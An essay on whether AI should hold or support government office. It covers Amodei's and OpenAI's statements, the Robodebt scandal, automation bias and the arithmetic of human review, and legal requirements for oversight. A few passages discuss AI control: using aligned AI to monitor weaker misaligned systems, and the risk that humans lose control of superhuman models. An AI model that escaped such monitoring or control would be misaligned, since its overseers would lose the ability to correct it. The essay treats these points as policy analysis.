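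Not everyone believed him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz found that Amodei's post matched everything he knew of Amodei's public statements. Amodei says that if he favored the idea he would advocate it openly, as he has with other unpopular views. This is only slightly reassuring, because his company had just sold shares to the public, which gave him strong reasons to keep such a view to himself. But his colleagues' opinions aren't evidence of his own, and nobody has produced a statement in which he supports putting AI in charge of a government.

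### When the tasks are a government's own

Amodei separates governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks automation will save many lives, but he would limit how far AI builds its own successors and might slow some uses to protect jobs. He also thinks people may prefer to do some things themselves even if AI does them better.

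The distinction is clear in a self-driving car, where the passenger chooses the destination and the software only gets them there. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that the industry finds the two questions increasingly hard to separate, and they are hardest to separate in government, because much of governing consists of tasks.

Suppose a city has 50 empty flats and 900 families on its waiting list. The council's published rule gives ten points for a serious illness, five for each child and so on. An AI that checks the forms and adds up the points is performing a task, because the council has already decided who should come first. But suppose the law only tells the housing office to help "families in the greatest need". The AI now has to decide whether a sick grandfather counts for more than three children in one bedroom. If it makes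 such decisions for all 900 families, it has made the city's housing policy just by processing applications.

Whether Amodei's line holds therefore depends on how precise the instructions are. Laws are full of words like "reasonable", "suitable" and "urgent", often because legislators couldn't agree on anything more exact. Officials who apply these words routinely make small political decisions. To guard against handing those decisions to AI, a city could give it only the work covered by an exact rule and send the rest to a human. But the city would first have to identify which work that is, and it is unlikely to do so when its aim is to clear a backlog.

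The size of the task matters too. Amodei writes that AI is taking on "more complete or larger tasks". A task could be checking a form, managing the housing waiting list or, arguably, running the housing department. An AI that ran the department would do most of the job of the city official in charge of housing.

Some of Amodei's earlier examples fall on the governing side. Defence is a government responsibility, and most countries would want a human to answer for an autonomous weapon's choice of targets. Amodei points out that Anthropic refused to let its current models be used for this, despite the threat of legal sanctions, and says no other AI company did the same. Distributing resources is even harder to call just a task, because people disagree about who deserves what. Amodei offered an economy in which AI distributes resources only as a possibility, and suggested the AI's choices could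 derive from human values, but somebody would still have to decide whose values those are.

A car passenger has also agreed to the ride, but the family 51st on the waiting list never agreed to let an AI judge its need and can't apply to another city hall. So it needs an explanation and an appeal to a human, as Ruth did over her basement.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On November 30, five days after Amodei's post, Altman and Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how far AI should surpass humans. Their first principle is that the limits should exist and could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Under the second, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing,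 according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

They want to track progress partly by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely words. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies' scores are hard to compare and don't capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own scores because they come from its internal code.

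In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that the proposal didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Altman himself called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

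OpenAI and Amodei were addressing different problems. Altman and Brockman argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Limiting how capable AI becomes would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't stop a city from making an ordinary chatbot mayor. Amodei's argument is about legitimacy, so it rules out an unelected AI mayor however weak or well-behaved the system is. It doesn't cover how to keep control of a very capable system that holds no office. The two statements are compatible, and someone who worries about AI officeholders would want both arguments.

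### What each company stood to gain

If their stated positions are compatible, commercial rivalry may explain much of the dispute. Amodei accused other chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, and that every company keeps releasing models that can automate more.

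Anthropic had a lot to lose, having gone public the week before. On the day of the Axios report, its shares fell below their first-day price, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. There is no evidence that the report caused the fall. The company also makes its money by selling automation, so it suits Amodei to draw a line that forbids AI government but permits nearly all of Anthropic's products.

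OpenAI gains if customers and politicians think its main rival wants to put a machine in charge. It could also gain from shared limits. It had paused training of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", and Mills reports that Anthropic was in the lead, so a limit on every company would probably set Anthropic back most. Such limits could still be good for the public. Anthropic had also delayed training its next models by six weeks, although it said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

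Meta competes with both companies, and Wang's warning came just after one of them had achieved something Meta had not. Musk owns an AI company and another that makes brain implants, so he could profit from the fear that people will be like Labradors compared with AI. Ball works for OpenAI. The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, complained in *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* that his remedies could give a small group of companies a monopoly. Those remedies reportedly included restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few, and the companies would presumably include OpenAI.

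All of them also had a reason to reassure the public. Some AI leaders told Mills that talk of handing decisions to AI frustrated them because it fed a backlash against the whole industry. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

Amodei is right that the companies' products are alike. OpenAI sells agents that work for hours without supervision, and its technology reportedly runs Albania's Diella. OpenAI did cut off Victor Miller's chatbot, but for breaking a rule about campaigning. A company that is serious about human control could require it in its government contracts, for example by forbidding customers to let the model make the final decision on parole or on removing a child from home. Such a clause would be more convincing than a post on X because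 the company would lose some sales over it.

### "The Plan is No Plan"

Mowshowitz makes a harsher criticism that applies equally to Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but have nothing better to offer. They talk about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with help from wiser AIs, will work something out. He calls this "The Plan is No Plan". The only better alternative he sees is still to not build superintelligent AI.

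Two researchers who oppose handover show what he means. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, denies and disavows the silent consensus, according to Mowshowitz. His denial is one reason to doubt that everyone at Anthropic thinks alike, but his opposition alone doesn't prevent handover.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, has a more detailed plan. As Mowshowitz describes it, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI. Well-aligned systems would stay ahead of badly aligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks that on the current path this will fail and humans will quickly lose control. His plan depends on a cap on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's proposed thresholds might become such a cap if someone had the power to enforce them.

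Competition makes these plans unstable. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that opposing handover in principle is easy. In his view, embracing AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, so organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal.

Mowshowitz's criticism is convincing about superintelligence, but it has much less force against keeping a human mayor. A city can hold an election without knowing how to control superintelligence. And if every other option is worse or unstable, that supports his one exception as much as it supports a handover. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and gave no sign of what would make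 them stop.

A smaller step might help in the meantime. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Cities and ministries could publish similar figures about their own decisions. If a housing office reported that humans had changed 20% of the AI's rankings of families one year and 1% three years later, the council could ask why while the office still had people who knew how to do the ranking themselves.

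### The objection that nobody voted for it

Amodei answered the charge of handoverism by saying that AI should be subject to legitimate democratic processes. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that such a process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all. Nobody voted for machines that could replace most human work, and the article says people probably wouldn't if they had the chance. Anthropic once helped survey about 1,000 Americans on what principles its model should follow, but the company decided what to do with the answers. The article calls such exercises little more than market research.

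Democracies usually regulate inventions after seeing what they do, as they did with the car, rather than holding a referendum first. That approach works when people can correct their mistakes. Amodei warns that AI might come to improve faster than anyone can control, so he has less right than a carmaker to rely on later corrections. Voters still have a say through elected legislatures, which could restrict or ban the most advanced systems but so far have mostly chosen not to.

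In a podcast interview in February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he wouldn't do this today "because the legislative process is so slow". That reason is hard to reconcile with his argument about autocracy, because he says efficiency should never outweigh legitimacy. He could reply that a company's design document isn't a government, and that a slow legislature might make AI less safe. But if millions of people rely on Claude, and officials start to use it to apply vague laws, its values will affect how those people are governed.

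In September CBS asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He was open to some kind of joint oversight by several democratic governments, but he expected this to take years. He feared that any one government could abuse AI as easily as a company could. On November 30, a few hours before OpenAI published its proposal, he called for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. Such laws would give legislators some say over how companies build these systems, but the companies would still decide whether to build them.

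## Whether human officeholders with AI support stay in charge

Neither Dario Amodei nor Sam Altman wants an AI to run a government, but both lead companies that have sold AI to governments. The usual way to reconcile the two is to keep a human in office and have AI support them. If a benefits agency uses AI to check claims, for example, it gets most of the AI's benefit, while a minister still answers to parliament for wrong decisions. And if the AI does the work badly, the agency can stop using it without removing it from office.

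All this assumes that the humans will use the powers they have kept. Australia's government had ministers, departmental lawyers, an ombudsman and a tribunal in place when it automated the recovery of welfare payments in 2015, yet the scheme ran for four years without a proper legal basis.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

The Robodebt scheme used simple division, without AI, and treated people as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight. It is a troubling case for human control because officials who lose control of a sum they could check on a calculator are unlikely to do better with a language model.

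Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but employers could report a whole year's pay to the tax office as one figure. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, the scheme worked roughly like this:

1. A computer compared the income that employers had reported with the income the person had declared to the welfare department.
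2. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
4. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce the person's benefit in any fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment and the department demanded the money back, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

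This example uses invented figures and simplified benefit rules. Mia, a casual worker, earns $1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then has no work for 16 fortnights and claims $500 in each. She can earn $150 a fortnight before she loses any benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above that.

| Per fortnight | 10 fortnights in work | 16 fortnights out of work |
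|---|---|---|
| Mia's real income | $1,300 | $0 |
| Averaged income ($13,000 ÷ 26) | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | none claimed | $325 |

The system would record an overpayment of $175 in each of the 16 fortnights, or $2,800 in total. With the penalty, Mia's recorded debt would be $3,080, although she had declared her income correctly and owed nothing.

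Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford noticed the mistake in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

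The department had compared the same two sets of figures for years, but before Robodebt it treated a difference only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year, contacted the people concerned and asked employers for details if necessary. Under Robodebt the department sent 20,000 letters a week. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. In the pilots only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

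### The officials who could have stopped it

Humans were formally responsible for the scheme at every level. Staff at the Department of Human Services devised it. On February 20, 2015, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed in writing that the two departments should develop it, along with the change in the law it would need. Within two weeks, officials had written a proposal for the cabinet in which they didn't mention averaging and claimed that no new law was necessary. The cabinet approved the proposal.

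The most senior humans in the process approved a document that did not mention its main flaw. A cabinet that relied on an AI's summary of a proposal would be in the same position if the summary omitted a legal warning.

Officials had many later chances to stop:

| When | What officials had heard | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | The social services department's own lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Left averaging out of the cabinet proposal |
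| December 2016 and January 2017 | News reports described wrong debts and a young man's suicide, and the national council for welfare charities wrote to the minister about the errors | Defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
| 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about its legality | Gave him an untrue explanation, then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful |
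| August 2018 | Draft advice from outside solicitors concluded that the law didn't permit averaging | Left the advice in draft and carried on |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, reached much the same conclusion | Settled a court case and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November |

The tribunal that hears welfare appeals also ruled against income averaging in several cases. The department reassessed those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions.

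Robodebt's income averaging continued for nearly three years after the first wave of news reports. The government then had to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and write off another $1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the whole package of measures to save $1.7 billion. The Royal Commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and criticised officials' dishonesty as well as the method.

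### Who had to answer for Robodebt

Having humans in office didn't prevent the harm, but their decisions left evidence that other people had the power to investigate. Recipients took the government to court and brought a class action. The government that took office in 2022 had made an election promise to set up the Royal Commission, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and obtained more than 958,000 documents.

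The consequences for individuals were slow and fairly mild. The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate because it didn't expect to find significant new evidence (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*). The NACC later reversed that decision, and in March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 (Kate Chaney, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

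The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison, who had since served as prime minister, and referred nobody for criminal charges. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) quotes the reaction of Felicity de Somerville. The welfare agency had taken $11,500 from her bank account without warning.

The department's lawyers gave the right warning before Robodebt began, but officials had a savings target and ignored advice that got in its way. An AI lawyer would presumably have given the same warning. Supporters of AI officeholders could still blame human failings, since an AI with no career to protect might never have misled the Ombudsman. But an AI minister with the same savings target might also have ignored the legal advice.

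An inquiry into an AI minister might have had better records than the Royal Commission did, because a computer can log everything it reads and writes. The inquiry could have replaced or retrained the AI, but that threat wouldn't necessarily have made the AI more careful in 2015. The inquiry would have had to look for someone to blame among the people who chose the AI and set its target, and they could have replied that the AI made the decision.

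### What happens when people check a machine

Robodebt largely removed staff from individual cases. Putting them back is the natural remedy, and many governments require it, but Ben Green (2021) concluded that nearly all such policies rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways most people can't. His paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that staff must be free to use their own discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

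Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. It can make people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

People also overrule machines when they shouldn't. American judges often rejected a program's recommendation to release defendants before trial, which put more people in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. So telling reviewers to be more sceptical could replace one kind of mistake with another.

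Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations can make it worse, because people trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with reasons, even if the reasons have nothing to do with how the program works. Green thinks part of the problem is the job the staff are given. An agency buys a program because it predicts better than they do, then asks them to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

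Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a program that scores reports of neglect. Most of the research Green reviewed predates ChatGPT, and a language model can answer a reviewer's questions, which older scoring programs couldn't do.

Automation bias still occurs with language models. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial was small, and doctors who can examine a patient might notice more errors.

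The broadest evidence on joint accuracy comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, humans working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when the human was better, but adding the human tended to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed more promise. This suggests that an AI that drafts a mayor's letters will probably help, but that a mayor who has the final say on an AI's flood forecasts may make them worse.

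### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Human review can make decisions less accurate. Suppose the benefits agency's AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. A human reviewer checks every decision, corrects 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions. The error rate rises from 5% to about 8%.

- The AI makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 15 of them, which leaves 35.
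- The AI makes 950 sound decisions. The reviewer spoils 5% of them, which adds 47.5 errors on average.
- The total is 82.5 errors, so the error rate rises from 5% to 8.25%.

The reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of the AI's sound decisions, and the AI makes 19 sound decisions for every error. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 95% of the AI's errors or wrongly override no more than about 1.6% of its sound decisions.

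In general, if the AI's error rate is *e*, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its sound decisions, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. With the same reviewer, the result depends heavily on how good the AI is:

| AI's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.65% |
| 5% | 8.25% |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 14.3% |
| 20% | 18% |
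| 30% | 24.5% |

Human review improves accuracy only when the AI makes enough mistakes; otherwise it introduces more errors than it corrects. If the AI's error rate is 5%, this reviewer would be most accurate by approving every decision.

The argument that humans should stay in control because they catch mistakes gets weaker as the AI improves, and eventually the AI's accuracy becomes a reason to remove the human reviewer. Reviewers may also get worse at catching mistakes as errors become rarer, because someone who finds one error a week pays less attention than someone who finds ten a day.

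But some errors do more harm than others. If the reviewer mostly corrects decisions that would have left people without food, and mostly introduces errors that overpay someone by $20, the review may be worth having. In the example, the review reduces total harm if a corrected error would have done more than about 3.2 times as much harm as an added one.

Review could also protect the agency if the AI is worse than anybody realises. If parliament changed the benefit rules and the AI's error rate jumped to 30%, the reviewer would bring it down to 24.5%. But that protection is hard to justify when the reviewer makes the results worse in every normal year. The agency could detect the change with less harm by having experienced staff decide a random sample of claims from scratch each month and comparing their answers with the AI's.

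The calculation also doesn't apply to every decision an officeholder makes, because it assumes that each claim has a right answer. A mayor who rejects an AI's advice and keeps a library open is setting the city's priorities, not checking the AI's work. The argument for a human-led office is therefore stronger for such choices than for routine claims, where the human's main contribution may be to answer for the results.

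### What the law requires

The European Union's main data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. Green points out that an agency could avoid such a rule by paying somebody to click "approve". The EU's highest court made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. An agency whose staff nearly always follow the AI might therefore fall under the rule even though a human signs each decision.

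Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes many systems that help decide who gets public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

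These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 will require an agency to make oversight possible, but won't guarantee that it works. A reviewer can understand the system, know about automation bias, have a stop button and still wrongly override 5% of sound decisions. The Act also targets listed uses rather than high office, so Sweden's prime minister could probably keep asking a chatbot for second opinions on tax policy without anyone having to oversee the exchange.

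Australia had no binding framework for automated decisions in November 2026, more than three years after the Royal Commission recommended considering one. That month the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September that would require agencies to tell people when a machine had made a decision, explain its basis and offer a review. A government bill on disability support would let computers make decisions that call for discretion or judgment, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

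### What real control would cost

Reviewers need the authority to refuse an algorithm's decision, which Australia's home-care assessors lack. Since November 2025, they have had to enter details about older people into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a program that classifies how much support each person should get. The assessors can't change the result, even when they consider it clinically wrong. iTnews reported that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. In October 2026 the Ombudsman called the tool unfair and recommended letting assessors correct its results themselves, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

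Authority to override the AI is most useful where the human has information that the AI lacks. An assessor who has visited someone at home may know things that were never recorded on the form, while a reviewer who sees only the AI's data has less to add. The reviewer calculation therefore does not necessarily count against this recommendation.

Reviewers also need time. Twenty minutes on each of 1,000 claims comes to about 333 hours, or roughly nine working weeks for one person. At two minutes each, the reviewer would finish within a week but probably catch very few errors. An agency that bought AI to save money will want to avoid paying for the extra eight weeks.

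Requiring reviewers to give written reasons would make it harder for them to approve decisions without reading them. Some American agencies already require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but without a similar rule for agreeing, agreement is the easier option. It would be fairer to ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whichever way the reviewer decides. Green also cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its answer. But reviewers who work through the whole case first save little time by using AI. Reviewers can also get a chatbot to write their reasons, so the agency would sometimes have to question them in person.

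A mayor could use a similar method with little effort by asking the AI for three possible budgets and the main effects of each, without a recommendation. The mayor would then have to choose. The AI would still influence the choice by deciding which three to present, so staff should be free to add a fourth.

Published records would let outsiders see whether the human ever disagrees with the AI. An agency could release its decision rules, the AI's recommendations with names removed, and how often staff rejected them. In Australia, the information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four even disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Publication would also let fraudsters study the rules, and a minister's political opponents would quote every rejected warning. An agency can reasonably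 keep a few fraud checks secret, but not the formula for calculating a debt. If the public had seen Robodebt's formula in 2015, a student with a summer job could have found the flaw.

Independent auditors must be able to inspect automated systems themselves. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt while it was running, relied heavily on what the departments told him and concluded that it raised accurate debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended in its *Report* (2023) that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman, and that a body have the power to audit both the technical side of automated decisions and their fairness. Such a body would need people who understand AI models, and AI companies can pay them much more than a government normally does.

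A second supplier can also help narrow down which decisions a person needs to check. Suppose the benefits agency buys another AI that is also wrong in 5% of cases, and that the two systems' errors are unrelated. On yes-or-no decisions they would disagree about 95 of the 1,000 claims, and those 95 would include all but two or three of the first system's 50 errors. If the reviewer from the earlier example checked only those claims, they would do less than a tenth of the work, and the final error rate would fall from 5% to about 3.8% instead of rising to 8.25%.

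The gain would be smaller in practice, because models from different companies probably share many mistakes. The agency would also have to pay for and update two systems. But it would have a replacement ready if one company withdrew its model, and no single company could shape every decision. Lazar notes that the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS, the program that scores defendants, could affect cases in dozens of places by telling engineers to use a different idea of fairness. The United Arab Emirates has a similar weakness because it has one AI adviser at every level of government.

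Expiry dates would force officials to decide again whether to use the AI. The agency's permission might lapse after three years unless parliament received the audit results and renewed it. Suppliers would charge more for a contract that might end, and a busy parliament might renew without reading anything. Australia's government twice extended Robodebt to cover more years of income, so a renewal is only useful if somebody has to present evidence that the system works.

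People who think a decision is wrong need to be able to appeal to a human with the power to change it. Appeals also direct human attention to the cases most likely to contain errors, although many people with good grounds won't have the time or confidence to appeal. In the Robodebt cases, competent tribunal members found the right answer, but the department changed only the debts under appeal. Abiri proposes that a successful challenge should correct the rule as well as the individual result. That would be expensive, since one appeal could oblige the agency to reopen thousands of old cases, but in Robodebt it would have been far cheaper than waiting until 2020.

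Finally, the agency can't realistically switch the AI off unless its staff can do the work without it. Their skills may fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in about 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some of the drop. An agency could keep its staff in practice by having them decide one claim in 20 unaided, which would also supply the random sample for checking the AI. Those claims would take longer, and if the AI is better, a few more of them would be wrong.

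A small city couldn't afford all of these measures. It should probably begin with those that don't rely on a tired reviewer noticing something at the right moment, such as audits, expiry dates and appeals that can change the rule. Green would begin even earlier, by requiring an agency to explain in writing, before it adopts an algorithm, why the algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency couldn't start using the algorithm until the public had been able to examine this report and a democratic body had approved it.

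This would delay good systems along with bad ones, but Robodebt would have had trouble winning approval. To make averaging lawful, the government would have had to ask parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had already received benefits. The Royal Commission was certain that parliament and the public would have resisted, and officials avoided the argument by leaving averaging out of the proposal.
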